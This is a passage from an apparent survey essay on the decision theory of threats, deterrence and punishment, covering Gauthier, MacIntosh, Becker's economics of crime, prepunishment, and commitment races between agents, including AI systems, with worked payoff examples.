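| Jailing thieves | Yes, if jail costs more than the thefts it physically prevents | The part meant only to deter | Not if the law and the sentence are fair; yes compared with being left alone |

The influence test is the best of the three for deciding what to ignore. A refusal policy works by making harm pointless, so it can prevent only harm intended to influence behavior. The baseline test is better for deciding what people may fairly complain about. But an agent that relied on the influence test alone would have to treat a court's deterrent sentence the same way as a robber's demand.

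### Gauthier's change of mind

Philosophers have also debated whether, if it is rational to commit to keeping a promise, it is also rational to commit to carrying out a threat. In 1984 David Gauthier argued that it is. He held that an intention is rational if forming it gives the best prospects, and that an action is rational if it was rational to intend it. That reasoning justifies both a farmer who repays a neighbour's help and a country that retaliates after a nuclear attack. Parfit challenged this early view with his threat-fulfillers and threat-ignorers.

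In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) withdrew his defence of deterrence. He compared two farming stories. In one, a farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. She will help him harvest only if he sincerely assures her that he will help her in return. He is about to retire to Florida and cares nothing for her or his reputation, so once she has helped him, he gains nothing more by helping her. Gauthier thought it rational for him to help her anyway, because even after helping her he does better than if he had given no assurance and harvested alone.

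In the other story, two farms share a lane. The neighbour at the far end proposes to stop helping with its upkeep, expecting the nearer farmer to maintain it alone. The nearer farmer threatens to let the lane decay. If the threat fails and he carries it out, the lane is ruined, which is worse for him than if he had said nothing and maintained it alone. Gauthier concluded that carrying out the threat would be irrational, and that a rational person who knows this can't sincerely make it. An assurance differs from a threat because the time to act on an assurance comes after it has worked, while the time to act on a threat comes after it has failed.

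This rule also excludes some useful assurances. Gauthier gave an example in which harvesting alone is worth 5 to a farmer, while mutual help is worth 8 with a probability of 80 per cent and 0 otherwise. Mutual help is worth 6.4 to him on average, so he would like to promise his neighbour that he will return her help. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise leaves him with 0 instead of 5, so under the rule he shouldn't keep it. His neighbour gets 10 if he returns her help and 0 if he doesn't, so a promise to help only if he is lucky is worth 8 to her on average. She would turn it down because she gets 9 by harvesting alone.

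Gauthier's solution was to judge an action as part of a policy. A firm may have a policy of retaliating when rivals cut their prices. If the firm does better with the policy than without it, retaliating can be rational even when it brings a loss on that occasion. In the running example, a threatener that makes ten threats, of which eight succeed, gains 32 points and loses 2 by punishing the other two targets. It is still 30 points ahead, so by Gauthier's standard it can rationally carry out the failed threats.

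The 1994 view therefore allows some threats as well as assurances. It rules out isolated threats and "apocalyptic" ones, which would harm the speaker more than the policy could ever make up for. Gauthier added that the rational response to a would-be threatener may be a policy of resistance, and that all threats might be irrational if everyone were fully rational. His argument also reveals a weakness in the cost test. A failed threat leaves the speaker worse off than silence if we consider it alone, but perhaps not if we compare it with having had no policy of making threats. The influence test classifies it as a threat in both cases.

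### Do assurances and threats stand or fall together?

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, argues that Gauthier can't justify assurances without also justifying threats. Suppose someone will make himself 80 per cent likely to cooperate with you if you guarantee that you will then cooperate with him. You may have to keep your word knowing that he has already cheated you. Your guarantee is a threat in Gauthier's sense, even though it looks like an assurance, because keeping it could leave you worse off than if you had never given it.

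Even keeping an ordinary assurance means giving up an advantage. A farmer who returns his neighbour's help could do better by leaving for Florida instead. MacIntosh thinks this differs only in degree from carrying out a failed threat. The farmer is still better off than if he had made no promise, unlike someone whose threat has failed. But someone who refuses to make a threat because it might fail could be accepting a near-certain disaster to avoid an unlikely one.

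MacIntosh also thinks that neither of Gauthier's theories justifies keeping an assurance. Once the neighbour has helped, the farmer's intention can no longer influence her. If he then chooses the intention that serves him best, he will leave. The neighbour can foresee this, so she won't help him in the first place.

MacIntosh's own solution is for agents to change what they want. Before making a threat, a rational agent would come to prefer retaliating against anyone who defied it, and before giving an assurance, it would come to care more about keeping its word. When the time came to follow through, it would be doing what it then wanted. MacIntosh thinks a fully rational agent would change its preferences automatically, just as it changes its beliefs when it gets new evidence. An editor at the journal objected that the agent's life would still go horribly if it had to retaliate, whatever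 it had come to want. MacIntosh replies that no fixed measure of a good life could consistently guide an agent through such situations.

A simple version of the cost test fails when an agent changes what it wants. If the threatener in the running example came to value punishing refusals at 2 points, it would gain 1 point by punishing instead of losing 1. The influence test has to cover such changes, even if no one can identify a moment when the agent decided to change. It should check whether the agent would have acquired the desire if retaliating could never influence anyone. If MacIntosh is right, the ability to give reliable assurances also lets an agent make credible threats, so its partners can't take its honesty as a sign that it will never threaten them.

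### Is deterrence just a threat by another name?

A robber threatens to blow up a bank unless it hands over its money. Another bank announces that it will blow up its own vault if anyone tries to rob it. Both would destroy something at a loss to themselves in order to change someone else's choice, yet we call the first extortion and the second deterrence. Decision theory can't separate the two on moral grounds, because it treats agents the same whether or not we approve of their preferences.

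The objection even applies to a refusal policy. Suppose a bound threatener threatens a target that has committed to refuse. By refusing, the target gets −10 instead of −4 and leaves the threatener with −1 instead of 4. The target harms both sides only because such a policy influences threateners, so its refusal policy is itself a threat under the cost and influence tests. A threatener could use the same tests to justify ignoring the policy.

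The best reply compares each side's outcome with what it would get if the two never interacted. A threatener facing a committed refuser can stay away and get 0, the same as if the target did not exist, but a target facing a committed threatener can get at most −4. Likewise, a robber who stays at home loses nothing when a bank rigs its vault, and a state's laws against theft take nothing from someone who had no plans to steal. This difference comes from the structure of the game and does not depend on who describes it. But both sides must agree on the baseline. When two countries claim the same territory, each can describe its own threats as defence, and their different ideas of what is fair can lead to war.

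*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a more practical answer, which is that people condemn extortion because the possibility of it harms most agents, and accept retaliation because the possibility of it may benefit most agents by supporting cooperation. Its example is a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency. Such a law is technically extortion if an egoist would otherwise walk past, but the average person gains from it. This argument will persuade an agent that doesn't know whether it will make or receive future threats, but an agent confident that it will only make them has less reason to accept it.

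Warning thieves in advance can't be enough by itself to justify the state in punishing them, since the robber gives warning too. In *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, Farrell notes that harming one person to deter others looks like using that person as a means, and that some people try to avoid this problem by giving advance warning. He prefers to call these warnings threats and thinks it far from obvious how announcing a harm could help to justify it, although he goes on to develop a defence of this kind.

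### Negotiating instead

Some people think agents shouldn't set incentives for each other at all. They consider even a welcome incentive manipulative, because one agent arranges the world so that another's values lead it to do what the first wants. They would prefer that agents negotiate, so that each can make an informed choice. The agents don't have to actually talk, because each can work out what a respectful negotiation would have led to and act accordingly.

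This view fits the mortgage case well. A borrower who fully understood the terms might well agree to a repossession clause, because the bank would not lend without one. A thief might even have agreed to laws against theft, since they protect his own property too. It is much harder to imagine anyone agreeing to let a stranger push boulders at them.

But the view still lacks a formal statement, and negotiators must also consider what happens if they fail to agree. A bank that can walk away from the talks already gives the borrower an incentive to accept its terms. If either side may choose what happens after a breakdown, it can choose something terrible for the other and use that as a threat in the talks. To prevent this, the agents would first have to agree on a baseline for what each may do if the talks fail.

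## Does punishment stay efficient when its targets can foresee it?

If an agent should ignore harm that exists only to influence it, the same reasoning seems to apply to punishment by courts. Some advocates of refusal policies accept this, and claim that sufficiently smart agents will disregard punishment that exists only to deter. They expect lawmakers who foresee this to drop such penalties, and think it would be dangerous to build a society whose laws would stop working if its citizens became more rational. They don't object to locking up people who would otherwise commit more crimes, or to refusing to trade with them, because these measures help everyone else even if nobody changes their behaviour.

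The economic theory of law enforcement starts from nearly the opposite idea, which is that punishment works because people foresee it.

### Probability times severity

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to benefit more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. For someone indifferent to risk, a penalty deters in proportion to its probability times its severity, so a 10 per cent chance of a $1,000 fine deters as much as a 1 per cent chance of a $10,000 fine.

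Becker then asked which policy would minimise the total loss to society, which he wrote as

*L* = *D*(*O*) + *C*(*p*, *O*) + *bpfO*.

Here *O* is the number of offences, *D* is the harm they do minus what the offenders gain, and *C* is the cost of catching and convicting people. The last term is the loss from punishment, where *p* is the probability of conviction and *f* is the offender's loss from being convicted. The factor *b* converts the offender's loss into a loss to society. It is about 0 for fines, because someone else receives the money, and above 1 for prison, which hurts the prisoner and also requires guards and buildings.

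Foreseen punishment can add little to the loss because the last term shrinks as the number of offences falls. A penalty that deters everyone adds nothing, however severe it is. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) describes such a case. Suppose courts catch every offender and jail only those whose offence did more harm than they gained from it. If the sentences are long enough, nobody commits such an offence, so nobody goes to prison.

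But catching offenders is expensive. In 1965 the United States spent about $3.2 billion on police, prosecution and courts, and only about $1 billion on prisons and other corrections. The measure of efficiency used so far counts only the losses from punishing, so it leaves out the larger amount.

To save on policing, a government could catch very few offenders and punish them very severely. In Becker's model, this is the cheapest policy if offenders are neutral about risk. Becker noted that juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe. Early statistical work on American states suggested that offenders respond more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of the penalty. In his model, this means they like taking risks. He expected better policing to reduce the need for severe punishment, and thought this might explain why penalties had become milder as police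 methods improved.

A policy of catching few offenders also relies on offenders knowing the odds of being caught but not whether they will be. If customs officers open one crate in ten and a smuggler can predict which one, the smuggler will use the other nine, and no fine, however large, will stop the smuggling. Foresight therefore strengthens deterrence if it shows offenders that punishment is likely, but weakens it if it shows them when they will escape.

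### A punishment policy in numbers

Suppose an offence raises the offender's payoff by 4 and lowers the punisher's by 6. Punishing lowers the offender's payoff by a further 10 and the punisher's by a further 3.

| What happens | Punisher gets | Offender gets |
|---|---|---|
| No offence | 0 | 0 |
| Offence, no punishment | −6 | 4 |
| Offence, then punishment | −9 | −6 |

Without a punishment policy, every potential offender commits the offence, and the punisher loses 6 to each. Now suppose the punisher punishes every offence, but a share *u* of potential offenders commit it anyway. The punisher loses 9 to each of those and nothing to the rest, or 9*u* on average. The policy pays if

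9*u* < 6, that is, if *u* < 2/3.

If 10 of 100 potential offenders ignore the penalty, the punisher loses 90 points instead of the 600 it would lose without the policy. Each punishment takes 13 points from the two sides combined, so the policy's punishments take 130 points in total, or about 1.4 per deterred offence. That figure falls to about 0.13 if only one offender ignores the penalty and rises to 19.5 if 60 do, though even then the punisher is slightly better off with the policy than without it.

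A policy that benefits the punisher may still do more harm than good overall. By Becker's standard, an offence does net damage of only 2, because the punisher loses 6 and the offender gains 4. A punished offence then causes a total loss of 15, so the policy reduces the overall loss only if *u* is below 2/15, or about 13 per cent. Polinsky and Shavell note that some writers doubt that criminals' gains should count at all. If we leave them out, the limit rises to 6/19, or about 32 per cent. The punisher may still gain from the policy when *u* is above this higher limit.

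Like a threatener, the punisher can save points by punishing only some offences. Would-be offenders who don't know which offences will go unpunished stay honest as long as the chance of punishment is above 4/10. If the punisher punishes half of all offences, it loses an average of 7.5 points per offence instead of 9, and the policy is worthwhile for values of *u* up to 0.8.

### What mistakes do to deterrence

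Real punishers miss some offences and punish some innocent people. Let *m* be the share of offences the punisher misses, and *e* the share of innocent agents it punishes by mistake. An agent that commits the offence gains 4 and loses 10(1 − *m*) on average, while one that doesn't still loses 10*e*. The penalty therefore deters only if

10(1 − *m* − *e*) > 4, that is, if *m* + *e* < 0.6.

Polinsky and Shavell derive a general version of this condition. Punishing the innocent weakens deterrence as much as failing to punish the guilty does, because someone who may suffer the penalty anyway has less to lose by offending. Corrupt officials who threaten to frame innocent people weaken deterrence in the same way. If offenders expect to lose $1,000 and innocent people expect to lose $200 to such officials, the law adds only $800 to the cost of offending.

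A stricter standard of proof reduces wrongful punishment but lets more offenders escape. Better evidence can reduce both errors. Suppose the punishment is 10 points and the punisher has one clue, which is right 65 per cent of the time whether the suspect is guilty or innocent. The punisher then punishes 35 per cent of innocent suspects and misses 35 per cent of offenders. Offending adds only 3 points to an agent's expected punishment, less than the 4 points the agent gains by offending. If the punisher instead follows the majority of three such clues, each independent of the others, both error rates fall to about 28 per cent. Offending then adds 4.4 points to the expected punishment, which is just enough to deter the agent.

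The table applies these figures to 1,000 potential offenders, of whom 100 would offend whatever the penalty. Without any policy, the punisher would lose 6,000 points.

| | One clue | Three clues | Very good evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each kind of error | 35% | 28% | 5% |
| Offences committed | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Guilty agents punished | 650 | 72 | 95 |
| Innocent agents punished | 0 | 252 | 45 |
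| Punisher's total loss | 7,950 | 1,572 | 1,020 |

With one clue, the policy is worse for the punisher than doing nothing. With three clues, it deters nine in ten, but most of the agents it punishes are innocent. Further improvements save fewer points for the punisher but spare many innocent agents.

A punisher that can model its suspects well has better evidence. When the suspect is a program, an investigator may be able to run a copy on the inputs the suspect received and see whether the copy commits the offence. This could clear an innocent program as well as convict a guilty one, if the investigator has the right inputs.

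Deterrence also depends on the chance of punishment that offenders perceive, and they may take a long time to notice a change. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of an authority that raises the chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent but sees little effect for a year. In the running example, if the punisher punishes half of all offences but offenders put the chance at 30 per cent, they all offend and the punishments achieve nothing. An agent that could read the punisher's policy would not make this mistake. It also would not be fooled by an authority that hides a low detection rate in the hope that people will overestimate it.

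### Punishment before the offence

A punisher that can predict offences might act before anyone commits them. *The Consequentialist Problem with Prepunishment* argues that this can destroy deterrence. In its main example, a company called MegaTech lets employees collect their own pay from a vault on Fridays. Every Monday, it predicts who would steal and fires them. By Friday, any firing has already happened, so an employee who obeys rules only to avoid penalties would steal. The company foresees this on Monday and fires them.

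Suppose MegaTech has 100 employees. Of these, 30 would never steal, 60 would steal only if they could get away with it, and 10 would steal whatever the penalty. If the company always catches thieves afterwards, it punishes 10 employees. If it relies entirely on perfect predictions, it punishes 70. With the payoffs above, the company's own loss rises from 90 to 210, even though nobody steals any more, and the total loss from punishment rises from 130 to 910.

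The paper also considers systems that combine both methods. If a company catches 80 per cent of would-be thieves in advance and 10 per cent of the rest afterwards, it punishes 82 per cent overall. But an employee in the vault faces only a 10 per cent risk, too low to deter anyone with the payoffs above. If the two rates are swapped, the company still punishes 82 per cent of would-be thieves, but the employee in the vault faces an 80 per cent risk, which few people would take. The paper therefore recommends keeping punishment after the fact much more reliable than punishment in advance. It also suggests acting on a prediction only after someone has taken a substantial step towards the crime, such as buying a gun. People who know they might be tempted can then avoid punishment by not taking that step.

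This problem affects causal and evidential decision theorists, who would both steal on Friday. A functional decision theorist would not steal, because it treats Monday's prediction as depending on the same reasoning it uses on Friday. If the 60 employees who obey only to avoid penalties all reasoned this way, MegaTech would fire only 10 people and lose 30 points. The kind of reasoning that supports refusing threats can therefore make an agent easier to deter.

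These employees also have no reason to treat the firing policy as a threat they should ignore. Firing a likely thief costs MegaTech 3 and saves it 6, so the company would do it even if the policy influenced nobody. The claim about smart agents is about penalties that don't have this kind of benefit.

### Offenders who ignore punishment

So far the share *u* of offenders who ignore the penalty has been held constant. But a smart agent might choose to join them. Suppose it commits to offending no matter what the punisher does, and the punisher foresees this. The punisher will lose 9 if it punishes and 6 if it doesn't. If it is free to choose, it saves 3 by not punishing, and the offender keeps its gain of 4. Other agents then have reason to make the same commitment. As they do, *u* rises towards 1 and the policy stops deterring offences.

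The policy still works if the punisher has also committed itself. An agent then gets −6 if it offends and 0 if it obeys, so an agent that foresees this commitment does better to obey.

This collapse follows partly from Becker's own reasoning. He argued for milder penalties for groups that respond little to punishment, such as the very young, the insane and people who kill on impulse. An agent that has committed itself to ignoring punishment doesn't respond at all. People in Becker's groups don't become unresponsive to escape a penalty, but a strategic agent might. A punisher that exempts everyone it can't deter therefore encourages others to become impossible to deter.

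The argument for ignoring punishment rests on the same algebra as the argument for refusing threats. The table compares the offender here with the target in the threat game from the first section.

| What the agent does | Target of the threat gets | Potential offender gets |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in (pays, or obeys the rule) | −4 | 0 |
| Ignores the other side, which does nothing | 0 | 4 |
| Ignores the other side, which follows through | −10 | −6 |

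The offender gets 4 more than the target in every row. Adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change which choice is best, so if refusing the threat is rational, committing the offence is too, provided the other side is equally likely to follow through. Suppose a share *s* of punishers always punish and the rest back off when they foresee defiance. An agent that ignores punishment gets 4 − 10*s* on average, which is better than obeying if *s* is below 40 per cent, the same limit as for unresponsive threateners.

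The punisher is also in the same position as the threatener. Compared with letting every offence go, it gains 6 when its policy deters an agent and loses 3 when it must punish one. By the formula for a committed threatener, the chance of compliance must be above 3/(6 + 3), or one third, so *u* must be below two thirds.

Because of this symmetry, the argument for refusing threats is not enough by itself to distinguish a court from a robber. If foreseen defiance stops robbers, it also stops courts that are free to let offenders go. If a court can make defiance pointless by committing itself to punish, a robber can do the same by committing to carry out the threat.

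Courts and robbers may still differ in how likely they are to follow through. Judges apply laws that others wrote and don't pay for the prisons, and a court that handles thousands of cases has a reputation to protect. A robber usually acts alone and wants to get away. If well over 40 per cent of courts would punish a defiant offender, and well under 40 per cent of robbers would harm a defiant victim, then an agent can consistently obey the law and refuse to pay robbers. This conclusion depends on how courts and robbers actually behave, and it could fail if robbers learned to commit themselves as firmly as courts do.

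### Making an example of someone

Some critics of the claim about smart agents reply that a state gains by punishing defiant offenders because others are watching. Suppose 20 of 100 potential offenders have committed to ignoring the law. If the state punishes all 20, it loses 180 points. If it lets them go and nobody copies them, it loses only 120. But the state loses another 6 points for each agent who copies them, so if more than 10 do, it would have done better to punish. A state that expects more than 10 to copy them will therefore punish the 20 even if no law forces it to.

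A smart agent in today's society should therefore expect to be punished if it offends. Even if the threat of punishment would not deter that agent, the state has good reason to punish it, because doing so can still influence most of the people watching. Functional decision theory also recommends obeying in this case, since the state would keep its policy even if the agent defied it.

The reply assumes that enough of the other potential offenders are undecided. If the remaining 80 all reason as the first 20 did, they will also commit to ignoring the law, and punishing the 20 will not deter them. The state would then lose 900 points by punishing all 100 and 600 by punishing none. The claim about smart agents is therefore more plausible for a society made up entirely of them than for one smart agent among ordinary people.

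### Would a smarter society need deterrence?

Another objection is that a more intelligent population should be able to prevent crime at least as well as ours does. If people benefit from a system of punishment, smarter people should see this and find a way to make it work.

Suppose each member of a society has one chance to commit an offence that gains them 4 and costs someone else 6, and that if everyone offends, each is also a victim once. Each then ends up with −2, compared with 0 if nobody offends. Before anyone knows who will be tempted, they would all benefit from a law that punishes offenders and from binding judges to enforce it. If the judges are firm enough, nobody offends, so nobody is punished.

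But being smarter does not guarantee a better result. Foresight can hurt the agent that has it, as in the commitment game. Smart offenders could exploit the judges' foresight by committing to crime before the judges committed to punishment. Agents that read each other's programs could support a law like this one, but by the folk theorem, they could also settle on much worse arrangements.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on whether the agents can agree on the law before any of them commits to breaking it. It also depends on whether the same agents are both potential offenders and potential victims. If they are, and they all reason alike, functional decision theorists might not need the law at all, though this wouldn't mean that deterrence had failed. Each would see that if it offends, the others will too. It would then compare the −2 it gets if all offend with the 0 it gets if none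 do, and leave the others alone.

An agent powerful enough never to be a victim has no reason to agree to the law, which deprives it of a gain of 4 and gives it nothing in return. A society that wanted to restrain such an agent would have to rely on punishment or stop it directly.

### Exclusion, restitution and refusing to trade

Advocates of the claim about smart agents say a society can protect itself without threats by locking up or banishing dangerous people, making offenders compensate their victims, and refusing to deal with anyone it can't trust. These measures can also deter people, but the society would have reason to take them even if they deterred no one.

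The clearest case of punishment that stays efficient when foreseen is locking up an offender who would certainly offend again. In the running example, the punisher loses 3 points by doing this but avoids losing 6 more, so it ends up 3 points better off. The offender gains nothing by committing itself to defiance, because that only confirms that it is dangerous. Polinsky and Shavell show that even if prison deters no one, a state should keep someone imprisoned for as long as the harm they would do outside exceeds the cost of holding them. They add that this logic might justify imprisoning dangerous people who have committed no crime.

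Collecting restitution can also bring in more than it costs. Suppose a court can spend 1 point to take 6 points from an offender and give them to the victim. The victim's side gains 5 points by collecting, so it wants to collect after every offence. An offender who gained 4 points and must pay 6 would have done better to obey. If offenders could raise the cost of collecting to 7 points by hiding their money, restitution would no longer be worthwhile, and the court would need a commitment to enforce it.

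The victim loses nothing by refusing to trade if the offence shows that the offender is likely to cheat again. Otherwise it gives up whatever it would have gained from trading. If that gain is 5 points, the victim loses more by refusing to trade than the 3 points it loses by punishing in the running example. A smart offender could foresee that the victim would soon want to resume trading.

All these replies assume that carrying out the response benefits whoever does it, even after the offence. This may be true for many crimes. It is least likely to be true when the offender will never repeat the offence, especially if they have nothing to confiscate and need no further dealings with anyone. A society may then have only pure deterrence to rely on, and a smart offender would have reason to test that kind of punishment.

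### Unfair rules and collective refusal

Taxation looks like a threat because a government jails people who refuse to pay, but the government also provides services in return. Taxation also solves the collective problem that each citizen would like the others to pay for roads and courts. A citizen who refuses to pay on principle will probably go to prison without changing the government's policy.

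Some advocates of refusal policies reply that a population of smart people would not submit to unfair rules and would overthrow a government that imposed them.

The threat game gives a rough idea of how many targets would have to refuse to make a threat unprofitable. Suppose a government demands 4 points from each of 100 citizens, gives nothing in return, and has committed itself to punishing every refusal, which loses the government 1 point and the citizen 10. If one citizen refuses, the government still gains 395 points. It breaks even if 80 refuse and loses points only if more do. If it punishes 80 citizens, they lose 800 points in total, twice what all 100 would have lost by complying.

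Intelligence helps only if it enables the citizens to act together. If they can predict each other well, each may see that enough others will refuse, and a government that also foresees this will not make the demand. If they can't, even very smart citizens may each be better off paying. They also have to agree on which rules are unfair. If 60 citizens would refuse a tax on land and the other 40 would refuse a tax on wages, neither group is large enough to make its tax unprofitable.

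## What if the threatener commits to ignore the refusal?

A refusal policy protects a target only if threateners adjust to it, and a threatener can commit not to adjust. Suppose it commits to making the threat and punishing any refusal, whatever it predicts about the target. Refusing then no longer prevents the threat, and the target does better to give in and lose 4 than to refuse and lose 10. The threatener has as good a reason to make this commitment as the target has to adopt its refusal policy, since each wants the other to adapt.

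Suppose nobody can resist a hypnotic suggestion. A newly elected mayor with many secrets plans to visit a hypnotist on her first day in office, so that she can never give in to blackmail. The local crime boss expects this, and on election night he sends her a video in which a hypnotist makes him blackmail her even if she can't give in. If she now goes ahead with her plan, she only ensures that he will reveal her secrets.

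The threatener's own losses may not deter it. In *The Blackmail Equation*, a baron threatens to reveal his affair with a countess, which would ruin him too. If he can commit himself and is certain that she will then pay, he never has to carry out the threat, so it doesn't matter how much it would harm him, even if he also threatened to burn down his own palace. But this depends on his certainty. In the running example, the threatener needs a chance of compliance above 20 per cent if punishing loses it 1 point, and above 91 per cent if punishing loses it 40 points.

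### Commitment races

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the resulting contest between agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. When two such agents meet, each gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to.

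In this race, an agent goes first if the other knows of its commitment when choosing and yields to it, whichever of them acts earlier by the clock. Suppose a threatener commits on Monday to ignoring refusals, and a target that hasn't heard about this commits on Wednesday to refusing. The threatener's commitment didn't influence the target, so the target hasn't really moved second, and the threatener carries out its threat despite the refusal. But if the target predicts on Monday what the threatener will do on Wednesday, and resolves to pay, it has let the threatener go first.

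Collisions can happen even if both agents only want to defend themselves. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think about game theory and then alter themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. They meet many years later and end up locked into war.

Both solutions are well-known definitions of a reasonable deal. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose two systems must divide 90 computers and get nothing without a deal. System A gains 1 point from each computer. System B gains 2 points from each but can use only 45. Under the Nash solution, each gets 45 computers. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, A gets 60 and B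 gets 30, so each gains 60 points out of a possible 90. If A insists on 60 computers and B insists on 45, their claims total 105, and each regards the other as demanding more than a reasonable share.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who see this coming may commit before they have thought of everything important, because each gains by going early, although both would benefit if both waited. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Things would have gone badly if she had been able to bind herself to carry out the threat.

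Brutal threats and ruinous fights are fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo isn't sure they will be rare among AI systems. An AI system might bind itself by altering its code, and might be able to prove that it has done so more easily than a person could. Some systems may be too powerful to fear retaliation, or may see little value in a reputation. People also make such threats and get into such fights, especially where there is no authority to stop them. Kokotajlo thinks the stakes justify much more work on preventing disastrous commitments, though he doesn't claim they are the likely outcome.

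### Acting as if one moves first

Philosophers had argued about a similar problem decades earlier. Edward McClennen claimed that the standard assumptions of game theory would support the absurd rule of picking whichever strategy would turn out best if the other player correctly foresaw it. Two drivers who follow this rule in Chicken both go straight, each expecting the other to foresee this and swerve. McClennen blamed the assumption that a rational player expects the other to have predicted its decision. Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, agreed that the rule was absurd but denied that it followed from this assumption.

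Gibbard answers by distinguishing "if I am going to drive straight on, he expects me to" from "if I were to drive straight on, he would expect me to". A driver who knows that both players are rational may reasonably believe the first statement without believing the second. Gibbard compares the driver to someone who has won prizes of $58 and $67 and can collect them only by picking the right total from a list. If she is good at arithmetic, she can be confident that if she is going to answer $130, the total is $130. But she would be foolish to answer $130 just because it is more than $125, since her answer doesn't change the total.

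Functional decision theorists would accept the claim "if I were to drive straight on, he would expect me to" when the other player runs or models their decision procedure. Gibbard's warning still matters when both sides reason this way. The target believes that if it refused, the threatener would foresee this and leave it alone. The threatener believes that if it committed, the target would foresee this and give in. Each belief could be true of an opponent that is still willing to adapt. But if both agents act on these beliefs, neither adapts, and both beliefs are false.

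Two agents that can read each other's code may not both be able to predict each other. Gibbard describes two robots playing ampeh, a Ghanaian girls' game in which each player jumps on one foot. One player tries to match her opponent's choice of foot, and the opponent tries to avoid a match. Even if each robot can see the other's program, at least one of them must fail to predict the other in time, because otherwise both would win.

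### Does an updateless agent need to race?

An updateless agent might seem able to stay out of the race, because it can wait and then do whatever a wiser version of its past self would have wanted to commit to. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, accepts that this might prevent commitments that are merely ill-informed, if the agent can follow such a procedure and convince others that it does. For example, if system B insisted on 45 computers only because it had never heard of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, it could take that solution into account later.

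But updatelessness doesn't remove the incentive to ignore the other side's demands. If two updateless agents both ignore each other's demands, they are back to playing Chicken with simultaneous moves. Whether each agent risks standing firm then depends on its prior, meaning what it believed about the other before learning anything that might weaken its position.

In the running example, an agent is firm if it has committed itself without regard to the other, and flexible if it adapts to what the other does. Suppose that when both are flexible, each gets its way half the time. The threatener's payoff comes first in each cell.

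| | Target is firm | Target is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Threatener is firm** | −1, −10 | 4, −4 |
| **Threatener is flexible** | 0, 0 | 2, −2 |

The threatener does better by being firm if it thinks the target has less than a two-thirds chance of being firm. The target's threshold is lower, at one quarter, because a clash harms it more. If each believes that only one in ten of its opponents is firm, both will commit, and the threatener will get −1 and the target −10.

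Both agents made the choice that looked best given their beliefs. As DiGiovanni points out, capable agents won't necessarily avoid conflict, even though it always leaves them worse off than some deal they could have made. An agent may think the chance of a better deal is worth the risk of conflict, and two agents may start with different priors.

### Learning against bargaining power

Learning more about the other side can correct mistaken beliefs, but it can also backfire, as it did in the commitment game. A target that waits to see whether the threatener is firm before choosing will avoid every clash, but the threatener can then make it yield by being firm.

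An agent can learn about its opponent without observing it, just by thinking about what the opponent will probably do or about the incentives in the game. An agent that worries about discovering a reason to yield may therefore commit itself at once, based on vague first impressions.

A puzzle called counterfactual mugging shows the same conflict between learning and strategy. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the player for $100. If it lands tails, he gives the player $1,000, but only if he predicts that the player would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. After seeing heads, a player who pays loses $100 and gains nothing. The puzzle also works if the coin toss is replaced by whether the trillionth digit of π is even. An agent that expects to face this version has a reason not to work out the digit, even though knowing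 it might be useful for something else.

An agent that learns everything first and then chooses which facts to use still needs some way of choosing. If the choice depends on what it has learned, a target that learns of a threatener's commitment can compare −4 with −10, and it will choose to use the information, as the threatener expected. Otherwise, the agent must have decided in advance to ignore certain facts, so learning them makes no difference to what it does.

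Some defenders of updatelessness object that this makes it sound like a fear of information. They think an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, because it responds to each new fact as its past self would have wanted. Learning could harm it only if another agent punished it for having learned something, and punishing it would leave that other agent worse off. Critics agree that it can learn freely, but point out that it must use its prior to decide which facts its actions may depend on. Agents with different priors will decide this differently. If two agents both start out believing that opponents are usually timid, each may decide to ignore the other's commitments.

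A possible compromise is for an agent to use everything it can work out by thinking, and to be updateless only about what it observes. It would then never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. But an agent that had also committed to ignoring some results of its own reasoning might still be able to exploit one that hadn't.

### Revising a commitment

An agent that commits early may also fail to think of some possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) considers what the agent should do if it thinks of that possibility later. A closed-minded agent keeps to its plan, while an open-minded one asks what prior it should have had if it had thought of the possibility at the start, and follows the policy that would have been best under that prior.

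The essay illustrates this with a game of Chicken against a predictor, but the same reasoning applies to the running example. Suppose a target assumes that every threatener is responsive and predicts perfectly. It plans to refuse and expects never to receive a threat. When one arrives anyway, it realises that some threateners may threaten everyone. If it decides that it should have expected half of them to do so, it pays, because refusing would have lost it 5 points on average and paying only 4. If it decides that it should have expected 30 per cent, it still refuses, because refusing would have lost it only 3 on average.

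A responsive threatener can exploit a target that gives in under these circumstances. It foresees that a threat will make the target think of unresponsive threateners, so it makes the threat and collects 4 points. The essay considers a second type of open-minded agent, which returns to its original plan whenever revising the plan would let others exploit it. If half the threateners are unresponsive, this agent loses 5 points on average, while the exploitable one loses 4. The essay argues for the exploitable type because avoiding exploitation doesn't justify a worse overall result.

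Open-mindedness helps with ignorance, but an open-minded agent may still want to become closed-minded. One reason is that other agents may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which makes the policy more effective as a commitment.

### Is there any hurry?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI means artificial superintelligence) argues that agents in a *commitment race* need not rush. An agent loses its advantage only when it reads the other's commitment, so it can think for as long as it likes if it delays simulating the other. The main remaining limit is that if it thinks for too long and uses too much computing power, others can no longer simulate it to see what it decided.

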